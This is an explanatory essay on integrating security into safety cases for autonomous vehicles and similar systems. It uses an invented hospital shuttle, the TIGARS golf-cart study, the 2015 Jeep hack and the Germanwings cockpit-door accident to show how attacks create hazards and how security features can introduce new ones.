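# Safety-relevant security for autonomous systems

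## Why a safety claim needs security, and how much of it

Safety-relevant security is the part of computer security whose failure could hurt someone by putting a machine in a dangerous state, making such a state worse, or disabling a safeguard against one. The machines are driverless vehicles, robots, medical devices and other systems that act without a person approving each step. Engineers have traditionally handled safety and security as separate disciplines, each with its own standards, regulators and habits of thought, and much of the difficulty lies in connecting the two while keeping them distinct.

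*Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) distinguishes safety from security by direction. Safety protects the environment from the system, and security protects the system from the environment. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes them by intent, treating accidents as safety and deliberate attacks as security. The two tests usually agree, but they disagree when a stranger takes control of a vehicle and drives it at a pedestrian. This is a safety matter by direction, because the system harms someone outside it, and a security matter by intent, because the harm is deliberate. *Dynamic graphical models for security and safety joint modeling* (Bouissou, Kriaa and Piètre-Cambacédès, 2015) lays out the two tests as a grid and puts question marks in the cells where they disagree. Safety-relevant security falls largely in one of those cells.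 For assurance, the directional test is the useful one, since injury to a pedestrian is a safety matter whatever the cause.

### An invented shuttle

The example here is an invented driverless shuttle that carries patients and visitors around a hospital site. Its figures are also invented. It travels at up to 5 metres per second (18 km/h) on roads shared with pedestrians, wheelchairs and ambulances. Cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, cover the road ahead. Braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, the shuttle stops from full speed in two seconds and 5 metres. A remote operator can stop it or tell it to proceed by radio, and the manufacturer also delivers new software by radio.

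A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to injury or death. Examples are the shuttle moving towards a person it has not detected and the shuttle standing still across the ambulance entrance. The second is easy to miss because stopping looks cautious. The attack surface is the set of all points at which an attacker can influence the system. For the shuttle, these are the radio link, the update server, the operator's console, the maintenance socket and the cameras' field of view, where anyone can place an object. The software that recognises pedestrians is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from machine learning on example data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. An attacker can therefore also influence it through data, without breaking into anything.

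All this has to come together in one document, the safety case, which *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. For the invented shuttle, the top claim might be that it is acceptably safe for carrying passengers at up to 5 m/s on this one site. Smaller claims support it (the brakes work, the detector picks out people, the operator can intervene), and each needs evidence and an argument for why that evidence is good enough. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, military systems, offshore oil, rail and nuclear power already need explicit safety cases.

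### What a safety case takes for granted

The 2013 argument starts from the gap between evidence and claim. A brake test does not by itself show that a vehicle will stop next year. That conclusion needs a reason to think the result will carry over, and the reason depends on assumptions. To find the assumptions that security calls into question, Bloomfield and colleagues drew up a skeleton safety case for a device such as a smart sensor or an infusion pump (a machine that feeds a drug into a patient at a set rate) and went through it claim by claim. The claim that the device would stay safe in future rested on a review of later events, which their diagram restricted to "benign" ones. Similar assumptions about causes, boundaries and independence appear in several places in the paper.

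Conventional hazard analysis deals with worn parts, bad weather and tired operators, and none of these goes looking for a weak spot. Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a message on a noisy line. The sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and the receiver recomputes it to detect corruption. That works against noise. It fails against a person, who can alter the message and compute a fresh checksum to match, and stopping the person takes a code that depends on a secret key. In the case of the invented shuttle, a thousand hours of radio trials under heavy interference might show that a garbled "proceed" command never gets through, and would leave a forged one untested. The conclusion that Bloomfield and colleagues draw is a limited one. The hazards stay the same, and what may change is the judgment of how likely each is to end in an accident. (This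 holds until someone adds a security feature, which can bring hazards of its own.)

Engineers also draw a boundary around the system and trust whatever is inside it. They traditionally justified that trust by pointing to purpose-built hardware, which was supposedly immune to malware, and to the air gap, the lack of any connection to outside networks. The 2013 paper rejects both justifications because safety systems now use commodity parts and standard protocols, and because supposedly isolated systems are often connected. The invented shuttle never had an air gap, since it receives its software by radio. The boundary also crosses the supply chain. An evaluator tests one unit, and the buyer receives another that the supplier says is equivalent. An attacker could use a development tool to insert malicious code or to leave a finding out of the tool's report, which would corrupt the evidence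 before anyone read it.

Independence is where the arithmetic of a safety case is most exposed. Safety engineers like to place several barriers between a fault and an injury, so that all of them must fail together before anyone is hurt. Suppose that the invented shuttle's camera channel misses a pedestrian in one encounter in 10,000, and that the lidar channel does the same. If the misses are independent, the chance that both fail is

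P(both miss) = 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸,

or one encounter in 100 million. But both channels receive their software through the same radio update. Let q be the share of encounters that fall while a malicious update has blinded both. The chance becomes

P(both miss) = q + (1 − q) × 10⁻⁸.

With q at one in 100,000, the result is about 10⁻⁵, a thousand times worse than the figure in the safety case. If the shuttle runs for 3,650 hours a year and meets pedestrians at a steady rate, that value of q amounts to just over two minutes of compromised driving a year. The original test results are all still correct, and the error is in the multiplication.

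A botched update could do the same without any malice, and safety engineers know this problem well as common-cause failure. An attacker makes it worse by searching for the shared point, which an accident would hit only by chance, and by choosing the moment, since two minutes at visiting time do more harm than two minutes at dawn. There is also no long record of past failures from which to estimate q. Bouissou and colleagues list these among the differences between safety, which deals with random causes that stay fairly stable, and security, which deals with intelligent causes that evolve.

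The core argument is logical and needs little evidence, since a conclusion that depends on an assumption loses its support if the assumption is false. The finding that a significant portion of a safety case will have to address security explicitly comes from one simplified skeleton, so it is better taken as an indication than as a measurement. Attackers have reached physical equipment in documented cases. *Security Informed Safety*, a later article by two of the same authors, Netkachova and Bloomfield, describes the intrusion into Ukrainian electricity distributors on 23 December 2015. The intrusion disconnected 30 substations and cut off 80,000 customers, while a parallel attack tied up the telephone systems. Netkachova and Bloomfield counted it at the time as the third public example of a targeted intrusion that led to outages or physical damage, and called such attacks still relatively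 rare.

### The part of security that concerns harm

Taken literally, the 2013 paper's subtitle, "If it's not secure, it's not safe", would bring all of security into the safety case. Zhao (2026) reads it more narrowly in *此安全非彼安全*, an essay about the single Chinese word for both safety and security. He argues that a security problem may defeat a safety argument, but that this doesn't make security and safety the same thing.

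*Impact of security on safety*, an entry in the University of York's Body of Knowledge on the assurance of robotics and autonomous systems, also takes the narrower reading. The Body of Knowledge does not focus on security assurance in general, because security often concerns lost data or money. But attacks can also create hazards, so anyone assuring the system must consider the contribution of security at all stages. The entry adds that many robotic and autonomous systems are particularly vulnerable, which is a reason to take this requirement as seriously as the limit on scope.

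For the invented shuttle, the rule excludes many attacks. Copying the passengers' booking records is a serious breach of privacy on a hospital site, and tampering with the invoices to steal money is a crime, but neither brings the shuttle any closer to a pedestrian. Netkachova and Bloomfield observed that attacks on company computers and data, which caused financial loss and damaged privacy or reputation, were more common than attacks that broke equipment. A safety team that tried to address all of these attacks would spend much of its effort on events that injure nobody.

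Excluding everything labelled confidentiality would be a mistake, though. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that stolen product details or information about development tools can help an attacker prepare or escalate an attack. In the invented shuttle, the passenger list and the manufacturer's key for signing software updates are both confidential, but only the loss of the key would let a stranger write the braking software.

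Conversely, a loss of availability, meaning that a system is not there when someone needs it, can be dangerous even though an unavailable vehicle looks harmless. Many safety-critical systems enter a safe state and wait when they cannot continue safely, which for a vehicle normally means a controlled stop. Netkachova and Bloomfield found that this bias towards stopping makes denial-of-service attacks, which aim only to put a system out of action, relatively easy. If the invented shuttle stops whenever it loses contact with its operator, anyone with a radio jammer could halt it. That would be a nuisance on an empty road but a hazard if the shuttle blocked the ambulance entrance. A security failure should therefore be judged by whether it could hurt someone, given where and how the system is being used, rather than by its textbook category.

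### Four ways in which the requirements interact

Once some security requirements are in scope, they can interact with the safety requirements in ways that researchers commonly sort into four types: independence, conditional dependence, mutual reinforcement and antagonism. The scheme goes back to *Modeling safety and security interdependencies with BDMP (Boolean logic Driven Markov Processes)* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou, 2010). BDMP is a diagram technique that adds timing and changes of mode to the fault tree, which breaks an unwanted event down into the combinations of smaller events that can cause it. In *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021) credit the four relations to a later survey that Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou co-wrote, and try to define them more precisely.

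Two requirements are independent when neither affects the other. On the invented shuttle, the requirement that the handrail bear a falling passenger's weight is independent of the requirement that the booking records be encrypted. Two unwanted events A and B are statistically independent if P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). Kolb and colleagues consider this condition too weak on its own, because failures that jointly cause an accident can also satisfy it. They also require that neither event reinforces the other.

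Conditional dependence means that one requirement can hold only if another does. The invented shuttle's obligation to brake for pedestrians depends on the security requirement that it run only software signed by the manufacturer. Kolb and colleagues define the relation between events as strict implication, meaning that if A occurs, B occurs. Engineers usually mean something weaker, that after A there are no longer grounds to rule out B, which is enough to undermine a safety case. For example, a malicious update might alter the cabin display without affecting the brakes, so the security failure would occur without the safety failure.

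Sometimes a measure taken for safety also serves security, or vice versa, which is called mutual reinforcement. Suppose the invented shuttle has a simple electronic limiter, with no radio and no updatable software, that cuts the motor above 5 m/s. The safety engineers asked for it to guard against a faulty controller, but it also guards against a hijacked one. In a fault tree, the wrong command and the broken limiter are inputs to an AND gate, because an overspeed accident requires both. Such measures are worth looking for early, since one piece of hardware then supports both safety and security claims.

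Kolb and colleagues call two unwanted events antagonistic with respect to a third if at least one of them follows whether or not the third occurs. The stock example in the literature is locking a door, since a locked door can trap people in a fire and an unlocked one can let in burglars. The invented shuttle has a manual mode for moving it by hand controls. If manual mode requires a password, a porter who does not know it cannot move the shuttle out of the ambulance entrance. If there is no password, any passer-by can drive the shuttle away. Real conflicts tend to be less strict than this definition, because the dilemma often exists only in the first design considered. Here, a staff badge could replace the password, or manual mode could run without a login at a crawling speed.

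Attackers can also use a safety function to gain access. Kolb and colleagues describe an intruder who sets off a fire alarm because the alarm releases the locks. The lock and the alarm both work as designed, so someone who analyzed each one separately would find nothing wrong.

For most projects, the four relations seem more useful as questions to ask about each pair of requirements than as inputs to a formula. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) reports dramatic differences in results when the same events interact in different ways, so misclassifying an interaction can greatly change the result. Yet Kolb and colleagues examined 14 modelling techniques and found that none had introduced new constructs for the interactions. They concluded that the exact nature of the interaction is "still ill-understood". Individual methods can still help with a particular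 conflict. The pipeline study *Safety and Security Interactions Modeling Using the BDMP Formalism* ranks risks to safety, whether accidental or malicious, and uses a small example to show how to decide between conflicting requirements.

### Who should do the work, and what a limited scope can miss

There is a good case for safety engineers handing security to people trained for it. *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* describes two fields with complementary aims but different techniques, ways of assessing risk and cultures. Few brake engineers know enough to estimate how an intruder would get from a car park to an update server. If a safety team improvises its own threat analysis, the result may be worse than having no analysis, because it will look complete.

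Handing over the analysis does not hand over responsibility for what it means. In *From Bouncing Break-ins to Frictional Firewalls*, Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues examine vehicle braking and the two risk assessments that car industry standards call for, one for threats and one for hazards. Teams often carry them out separately, and the resulting requirements may interact badly, for example when security features compromise safety requirements. Zhao gives an example of the opposite failure, in which nobody asks about security at all. A safety case claims that the vehicle has a mitigation for every hazardous scenario identified. An attacker gets past the signature check on updates and installs software that changes a perception threshold. Reviewers who think only about safety will ask whether the list of hazards was complete, which it may well have been, but will never ask for evidence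 about the signature check.

The security specialist is likewise not trained to see that a shift in that threshold is worse than the theft of ten thousand customer records, and by the usual measures of a data breach it would look trivial. Netkachova and Bloomfield add a commercial reason for the two groups to work together: conflicts between safety and security can force a team to rework or re-architect the system. They give no figures for how often this happens, so the commercial argument rests on their experience as consultants. The arrangement Zhao takes from Johnson and Kelly's Safety-Security Assurance Framework fits these points best. It keeps the two assurance activities relatively independent but has them exchange the right information at fixed points, with security specialists explaining what an attacker could do and safety engineers identifying who would be harmed.

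The opposite complaint is that any limit on scope helps attackers, who are not bound by it. This complaint has some merit. Netkachova and Bloomfield distinguish ordinary attacks on company networks from attacks that do physical damage, but warn that the former can open the way to the latter. In their example, from January 2016, an employee of Israel's Electricity Authority, a government department, opened a phishing email, and ransomware spread to other computers on the network. They judge that it could easily have led to outages had nobody caught it quickly. A scope limited to "the systems that move things" would have excluded the computer that received the email.

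However, widening the scope to everything does not close the gap. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish resilience to the threats a design allows for from resilience to those beyond it, including threats nobody has thought of. No list of questions, however long, can cover those unknown threats. An unlimited scope also spreads the same few people over more material, so the update server gets far less attention than it needs. Anything the safety team leaves out is still protected if somebody else at the hospital is looking after it, and the team should find out who that is.

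A limited scope is defensible if each exclusion comes with a reason that someone can check later. The team for the hypothetical shuttle might leave out the booking server because no path leads from it to the driving software. If the hospital connects bookings to route planning a year later so that the shuttle can collect patients automatically, that reason no longer holds. A forged booking could then make the shuttle park across the ambulance entrance, even though nobody has changed its brakes, sensors or safety case.

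## Deciding which security questions belong in the safety analysis

To decide which security questions belong in the safety analysis, a team first lists the hazards. It then traces the data and functions that could produce each one and asks what an attacker could do to that data. An inventory of computers and cables usually exists already, but it is a poor starting point because it doesn't show which of them affect a pedestrian's safety.

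The list for the invented shuttle might hold five hazards: it moves towards a person it has not detected, leaves its route, stops where it blocks ambulances, opens or closes its doors at the wrong moment, or brakes hard while passengers are standing. The safety engineers probably have such a list, but they should look again at the entries they crossed off as too unlikely. The standard guidance is PAS 11281, a British Standards Institution code of practice on how security affects safety in connected vehicles. Its first edition, *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2018), warns that some hazards engineers had dismissed as incredible can become plausible under attack, such as sudden acceleration just as the brakes fail.

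For each hazard, the team then asks which function would have to go wrong, what data that function uses and where the data comes from, continuing until they reach a source outside the vehicle. The shuttle's steering depends on an estimate of its position, which depends on the satellite receiver, the lidar and the map, and the map comes from a server. *The risk assessment of ERTMS-based railway systems from a cyber security perspective* (Bloomfield, Bendele and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar analysis of the European system of train control and signalling. They went through the interfaces of the on-board equipment, noted which other components it trusted, and worked out what would happen if that trust were breached.

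For each data flow, the analysis needs to check what happens if someone alters the data, delays it or stops it from arriving. Any of these may cause a hazard, make one worse or disable a protection. The last possibility is easy to overlook. If an attacker delays the operator's stop command by half a second, the shuttle at full speed takes 7.5 metres to stop instead of 5, even though the delay does not send it towards anyone.

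The attacker's motive doesn't affect whether a security question belongs in the safety analysis. BSI recommends including attackers who might cause physical harm by accident while doing something else, such as spreading ransomware or mining cryptocurrency. For example, mining software on the shuttle's main computer would take processing time from the pedestrian detector.

### Starting from hazards

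Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (TIGARS for short), give a seven-step risk assessment for use with PAS 11281:

1. Describe the system and its surroundings, and agree the scope with the people who have a stake in it.
2. Collect the existing safety analyses, define the threats of concern and adjust the system models to suit.
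3. Look for conflicts between safety requirements and security policies, and settle them.
4. Carry out a preliminary risk analysis on the architecture, covering hazards, consequences, vulnerabilities, causes and existing protections.
5. Refine this into specific attack scenarios, concentrating on those with large consequences.
6. Rank the scenarios by the capabilities an attacker would need and by the possible consequences.
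7. Review the results, the remaining uncertainty and the need for further controls.

The team develops detailed attack scenarios only at step 5, after it knows which outcomes it cares about. The rail study followed a similar order. Bloomfield and colleagues began with a broad list of unwanted outcomes, including collisions, panic after an emergency stop and leaks of sensitive information. For the national risk assessment, they narrowed the list to two events, unsafe movement and failure to move when it is safe to proceed. They then drew fault trees to find the attacks that could lead to either event. An attacker could block, change or insert messages between systems, or compromise the systems' firmware or configuration data.

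They excluded attacks that only steal information, except those involving hazardous or high-value cargoes, high-value passengers, or thefts that prepare a later attack, and they gave their reasons. They kept parts with a low safety rating. Railway engineers grade functions by safety integrity level, from 0 for no safety requirement to 4 for the strictest. The signals had level 4 and the communications layer had level 0, but instructions to trains travel over the communications layer, so keeping only the highly rated parts would have left out a route an attacker might take.

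Step 4 can take the form of a HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study. A group goes through the design one connection at a time and applies a fixed set of guide words, each of which prompts a way in which the connection could depart from its intended behaviour. In the security-informed version, deliberate acts count among the possible causes and security specialists join the group. Here are the common guide words applied to the invented shuttle's lidar:

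| Guide word | Departure from intent | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No distances arrive | Broken connector | Cut cable |
| More | Distances are too long | Calibration error | Altered calibration file |
| Less | Distances are too short | Heavy rain | False light pulses |
| As well as | Extra objects appear | Reflections from glass | False light pulses |
| Part of | One sector is missing | Mud on the cover | Tape on the cover |
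| Reverse | Left and right change places | Installation error | Altered settings |
| Other than | The scan shows another time or place | Software fault | Replay of a recorded scan |
| Early or late | Data arrives out of step | Overloaded processor | Flooded network |

The accidental and deliberate causes listed in the same row often call for the same check, which makes a joint meeting efficient. But they can call for different ones. For example, a checksum would protect the calibration file against accidental corruption but not deliberate tampering. Bloomfield and colleagues want both safety and security specialists present because the group has to judge how likely someone is to exploit a weakness and what would happen if they did.

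### What TIGARS found on a golf cart

The TIGARS project applied step 4 to a modified Yamaha golf cart meant as a taxi on private property. The cart detects obstacles and adjusts its speed to the traffic ahead. It uses a stereo camera, a lidar and YOLO, a neural network that recognises people, vehicles and other objects in images.

Bloomfield and colleagues drew a simplified architecture of the cart and examined three interfaces. They chose ones involving machine-learning components, such as object detection and fusion (which combines information from different sensors), because these components add complexity and differ from the traditional parts of a road vehicle. The general method allows for extra security guide words, but they used a standard set for data flows and data values and added malicious acts to the causes. They assumed a sophisticated attacker with expert knowledge of the cart,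 because anyone can buy a vehicle once it is on sale and practise on it.

The published extract from the hazard log covers the first interface, the camera feed, under the guide word "no action", which here means that no image arrives. The group found two causes, hardware failure and lens tampering. Both lead to the same hazard, a spurious safety stop, because the cart makes an emergency stop when its adaptive cruise control fails. The log lists two protections, a cross-check against the lidar and checks before each test. The group recommended two more, a diagnostic for camera feed failure and another for image quality.

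Considering security leads to the second diagnostic. A camera with paint on its lens still sends pictures at the normal rate, so it would pass a check that the feed is live. An engineer thinking only of failed hardware could reasonably have included only the first diagnostic.

The parts without machine learning were vulnerable too. By sending false data to the planner, which sets the target speed, an attacker could drive the cart into obstacles that the lidar had already detected. The attacker could also apply the emergency brake whenever they chose, for example in the middle of a junction, which the University of York guidance on the same study describes as a hazardous place to stop.

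Separate laboratory tests in the same project suggest that the stopping hazard deserved more analysis than a line in a table. After one brake instruction, the cart could not accelerate again until it had stopped completely, even if the target speed had since risen. The vision system sometimes registered an object at a fixed, safe distance as too close and sent that instruction. An attacker would therefore need to cause only one false reading to stop the cart. The lidar missed some obstacles in the camera's blind spot or measured their distance poorly. Detecting obstacles is a different task from checking for a missing image, but these errors are a reason to test the lidar cross-check before relying on it.

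The cart in the study was a research vehicle, built to no automotive standard, and its developers had addressed security only in a preliminary way. Bloomfield and colleagues expect commercial vehicles to have stronger protection and accept that applying PAS 11281 to a more mature system might have given different results. They also tried only one of the seven steps and did not compare their findings with those of an ordinary HAZOP on the same cart. The study is evidence that the method can produce specific, useful checks, but how many hazards it finds that other methods miss is still unknown.

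### Starting from threats or from control actions

Security specialists in the car industry usually start with assets, the things worth protecting. ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, contains a procedure called threat analysis and risk assessment. The analyst identifies the assets and describes the damage that would follow from losing their confidentiality, integrity or availability. The analyst then works out which threats could cause that damage and by what paths, and rates its safety, financial, operational and privacy impact. The analyst combines the impact with a rating of how feasible the attack is to get a risk value, and the organisation decides what to do about the risk.

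A safety team can take from the results every damage scenario with a safety impact, but it should also read those rated as having only an operational impact. An analyst picturing an empty road could easily rate "Vehicle stops and will not restart" as operational for the hypothetical shuttle. But the stopped shuttle could block an ambulance and endanger the patient inside, who is not on a list of the shuttle's own assets.

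Šurković, Hanić and colleagues, in *Incorporating Attacks Modeling into Safety Process*, show how to connect an asset-based analysis to hazards. They studied a quarry where driverless electric carriers move stone, starting from an existing hazard list. For each asset, they looked for vulnerabilities, asked what an attacker would gain and identified ways to exploit the weakness. The countermeasures then became inputs to the safety requirements. They traced one attack, which floods a carrier's internal network with irrelevant data, to six of the eleven failures listed under the navigation and collision hazard, including late detection of objects, lost or delayed commands and inability to stop the machine remotely. They also considered eavesdropping but did not list it among the causes of that hazard.

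Another method, STPA-Sec, extends STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to security. STPA is a hazard analysis method that looks for unsafe control actions in a model of the system. A control action is a command that a person or computer gives to the thing under control. It can be unsafe in four ways: the controller fails to give it when it is needed, gives it when it is dangerous, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or ends it too soon or too late. For the invented shuttle, failing to give a needed "proceed" command would leave it across the ambulance entrance, and giving the command when it is dangerous would send the shuttle towards a pedestrian. The analyst then asks how an attacker could cause each of these failures.

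The model also includes the information the controller acts on, and the method is most helpful here. Suppose an attacker freezes the operator's video on a view of an empty road. The operator sends a genuine "proceed" command over a secure link, and the shuttle correctly obeys it even though a pedestrian is standing in front of it. An analyst who examined only the command link would find nothing wrong.

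For a vehicle like the shuttle, it is normally best to start from the hazards, since a safety analysis exists and the design is firm enough to draw its data flows. STPA-Sec is better suited to an early design with no settled architecture, or to a system in which people and software share control. A threat analysis is most useful when the company has to produce one anyway, or when someone reports a vulnerability and the team needs to know what it could affect. Šurković and colleagues designed their process so that a team can repeat it whenever the system changes.

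These preferences are based on what each method examines, because there is little evidence on how the methods compare in performance. The TIGARS project listed as a next step understanding how STPA-Sec differs from its own HAZOP. Combining the methods is sensible in any case. A team can take its hazards from the safety analysis, use control actions to check that no flow is missing, and ask the security specialists for the attack paths.

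### The shuttle's twelve flows

The procedure gives the following first pass for the invented shuttle. "Remote commands" includes the video the operator relies on, for the reason just given.

| Flow | If someone alters it | If it arrives late or not at all | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | A pedestrian goes undetected | The detector works from an old picture or none | In |
| Lidar | False objects cause hard braking | The check on the camera disappears | In |
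| Satellite positioning | The shuttle steers off its route | The shuttle stops, perhaps at the ambulance entrance | In |
| Map | A crossing loses its speed limit | A new crossing is missing | In |
| Messages from site equipment | A false "clear" sends the shuttle into an ambulance's path | The shuttle fails to give way | In |
| Remote commands | The shuttle proceeds when it should wait | The operator cannot stop or move it | In |
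| Updates | Malicious software disables several protections | A known fault stays in service | In |
| Drive commands | The shuttle accelerates or turns | Braking starts late or never | In |
| Door control | Doors open on the move | Passengers cannot get out | In |
| Passenger wifi | Passengers see false web pages | Passengers lose their connection | Out, if isolated |
| Ticketing | Charges are wrong | Boarding is slow | Out, if isolated |
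| Logs | Investigators reach the wrong conclusion | Evidence is missing after an accident | Out, if isolated |

The maintenance socket has no row because it is a way into the system, so it belongs in the analysis as a possible cause of altered updates and drive commands. A project team can easily miss door control if it thinks of safety only as driving, or dismiss satellite positioning if the site is small and has a good map. BSI advises that a system should not depend on external services to operate safely, and gives satellite navigation as an example because attackers can jam it.

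The last three flows cannot directly cause injury. Whether they can cause it indirectly depends on the wiring, so the decision stays conditional until someone shows that none of them can reach the drive network, which carries commands to the motor, brakes and steering.

### Why a radio can belong in the analysis

The 2015 takeover of a Jeep Cherokee shows the danger of excluding a part from the safety analysis because of its intended function. Since 2010, researchers had been demonstrating that they could affect a car's physical systems by injecting messages into its CAN bus, the internal network its controllers use to communicate. Critics replied that an attacker would need close physical access. Valasek and Miller responded by remotely attacking an unaltered 2014 Cherokee and gaining physical control of some of its functions, as described in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger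 Vehicle* (2015).

Researchers hacked a Jeep remotely through its radio, which lacked an authorization check, according to US-CERT's *Harman-Kardon Uconnect Vulnerability*. NIST's vulnerability record, *CVE-2015-5611*, states that an attacker on the same cellular network could modify the entertainment system's firmware, gain access to the CAN bus and control the vehicle's movement. Fortune (2015) reported that the commands reached the steering, brakes and transmission. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles, according to eWeek's *Researchers Demo How They Hacked a Jeep Remotely* (2015).

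The two specialists behind this demonstration had, by Fortune's account, spent a year on such work, so it shows what is possible but is little evidence of how often it might happen. Possibility is enough to bring a security question into the safety analysis. Whatever Fiat Chrysler's own safety analysis contained, a team that sorted components by purpose would have treated the radio as irrelevant to safety.

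BSI explains that such attacks work because devices on an in-vehicle network typically trust one another, so any of them can send a safety-related message to any other, and the receiver will act on it. Designers have a reason to link the radio to the rest of the car, because an entertainment system needs the vehicle's speed and the road noise to set its volume.

Under BSI's rule, the design should prevent a part unrelated to safety from causing a safety-related part to act unsafely. If the design cannot do this, the team should treat the first part as safety-related too. One solution is a one-way gateway, through which the driving system broadcasts information but accepts nothing back. Another is a gateway that passes only a short list of approved messages. BSI considers dividing the network this way probably the best available protection, but notes that it is hard to add to an existing vehicle.

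The invented shuttle needs slightly different evidence for each of its three conditional flows. Its wifi welcome page shows the next stop, which requires position data from the driving system. A one-way gateway would provide that data safely. But if the wifi shares a cellular modem with the operator's link, passengers streaming films could delay a stop command even if their traffic never reached the drive network. The team would have to either add a second modem or reserve capacity for the operator and show by testing that the reservation holds under load.

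Leaving ticketing out of the safety analysis requires proof that the ticket reader has no connection to the drive network or the doors. A wiring diagram from the design stage is weak proof, because installers sometimes add a cable for convenience. Inspecting the finished vehicle and trying to send drive commands from the ticket reader would be better.

Logs travel outward, so a one-way gateway suits them. They still matter when the hazard analysis excludes them. BSI notes that attackers frequently target logs to hide their actions, and it recommends recording logs so that attackers cannot modify them. The exclusion also assumes that nobody uses the logs to make safety decisions. In the invented shuttle, mechanics measure brake wear by hand. If they started scheduling brake repairs from the logs, an altered entry could leave worn brakes in service even with a gateway.

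### Requirements that belong to somebody else

Part of the fix for the Jeep was made outside the car. Fiat Chrysler produced a patch, and according to US-CERT it also worked with Sprint, the network provider, to disable access to the vulnerable port. During scoping, teams regularly find requirements like this that they can state but cannot carry out themselves.

The UK defence advisory *Cyber Security Advisory* (4 November 2025) describes how these decisions can go wrong. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory had hired a contractor to build a software tool that combines safety, security and human-factors analysis, and tested it on a case study about Pandora, a drone that delivers supplies to military units. The contractor had the narrow task of specifying a plugin for mobile devices that would track deliveries. In about a week, the contractor produced a requirements document that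 included 8 security requirements and 23 for human factors and safety.

Many of the requirements concerned the wider system. One stated that the drone must check its route for anomalies and detect GPS spoofing, in which false satellite signals make a receiver calculate the wrong position. This is sensible for a drone, but a phone plugin cannot do it. The advisory reports that some requirements appeared to go unnoticed while several people were entering material at the same time. It warns that requirements for the wider system might be lost if the scopes of related projects are still developing, and recommends passing them to the wider team or organisation with the analysis behind them. If another team already has the requirement, the extra analysis still strengthens it, and according to the advisory the savings should outweigh any duplication.

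The evidence comes from one exercise with one contractor, and the advisory presents the loss as a risk but reports no case in which it led to harm. Still, the same gap can open wherever two organisations work together. BSI published the revised PAS 11281, *Connected automotive ecosystems*, on 7 April 2026. Its scope clause broadly assigns threats, vulnerabilities and possible mitigations to security management, and consequences and safety risk to safety management, and expects each to inform the other. It also excludes the security of the networks used to communicate with the vehicle, so a shuttle team that followed the code would still need someone to secure the radio network.

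In the invented example, this problem arises with messages from site equipment. A controller at the ambulance entrance signals to the shuttle whether the way is clear, and the shuttle team concludes that the controller must sign its messages so that nobody can forge them. But the hospital's estates department owns the controller, and its contractor may never have heard of the shuttle's safety case. The team should send the department the requirement, the hazard behind it and the reasoning that connects them, and should record who accepted the requirement and when. Until somebody accepts it and the signatures work, the shuttle has to treat every "clear" message as possibly forged.

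## Finding the hazards a security feature can introduce

If the estates department signs its "clear" messages, the invented shuttle could stop in the wrong place for a new reason. Signing keys usually expire, and if the contractor forgets to renew the one at the ambulance entrance, the shuttle will reject every genuine "clear" from there as a possible forgery and wait. This can happen without an attacker and while the signature check is working as specified.

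A security feature is anything engineers add to resist attack, such as a lock, a password, a filter on network traffic, virus-scanning software or an intrusion detector. Adding one gives the system another part that can fail and another rule about what it will refuse to do. The team should therefore revisit the hazard analysis, as it would after changing its brake supplier. This step is easy to miss because the feature exists to protect something and a different team often installs it.

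HAZOP guide words also work on security features. "No" covers a signature check that does not run, so the shuttle accepts forged messages. "Late" covers a slow check that delays a genuine message. Guide words are less useful for finding harm from a feature that works as its designers intended, because they are meant to identify departures from intent. Past incidents are a better source of questions about that kind of harm.

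### The door that kept the captain out

On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. BEA's *Final Report* (2016), by France's civil aviation accident investigators, describes what happened. The co-pilot waited until the captain had left the cockpit, then set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. Less than four minutes later, the buzzer that signals a request to enter the cockpit sounded for one second. Over the following minutes, somebody called the cockpit on the interphone four times, knocked, and finally struck the door hard. The aircraft hit the ground about six and a half minutes after the buzzer.

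After the attacks of 11 September 2001, international rules required large passenger aircraft to have cockpit doors that stop hijackers by resisting small-arms fire, grenade shrapnel and forced entry. Either pilot must be able to lock or unlock the door from their seat. The designers also planned for pilots who collapse. A crew member outside can type an emergency code, which sounds a buzzer for 15 seconds. If nobody in the cockpit responds, the door unlocks for five seconds. But a pilot can cancel the request by moving a switch to LOCK, which also disables the keypad for five minutes, and can do so again when the time runs out.

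The cockpit door's locking logic works when the pilot is unconscious, and when a conscious pilot needs to keep out a hijacker who has forced the code out of a flight attendant. It fails when the conscious pilot is the danger and the people outside are the rescuers. As BEA put it, "A door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides." The switch is in the same position in the last two cases, so no lock design could have distinguished them.

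An American team of designers, airlines, pilots and flight attendants analysed the safety of the cockpit door in 2001 and judged the safety risks small compared with the new security risk. Regulators later refined the rules to cover sudden loss of cabin pressure, incapacitated pilots, access after a crash and failure of the door system itself. Both groups assumed that the threat came from outside the cockpit, and BEA found that a threat from inside was "not fully considered" at either stage.

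The accident record already contained some warnings. In 1999 an EgyptAir relief co-pilot, alone in the cockpit, put a Boeing 767 into a dive for reasons that investigators could not determine. The captain got back in and tried to regain control but failed, and 217 people died. In November 2013, after the doors had changed, the captain of a Mozambican airliner was alone in the cockpit when a descent to the ground was selected. The voice recorder picked up repeated knocking, and the crash killed 33 people. A team that asked who might be on the wrong side of the lock, and what an authorised person could do with it, would have had these accidents to consider.

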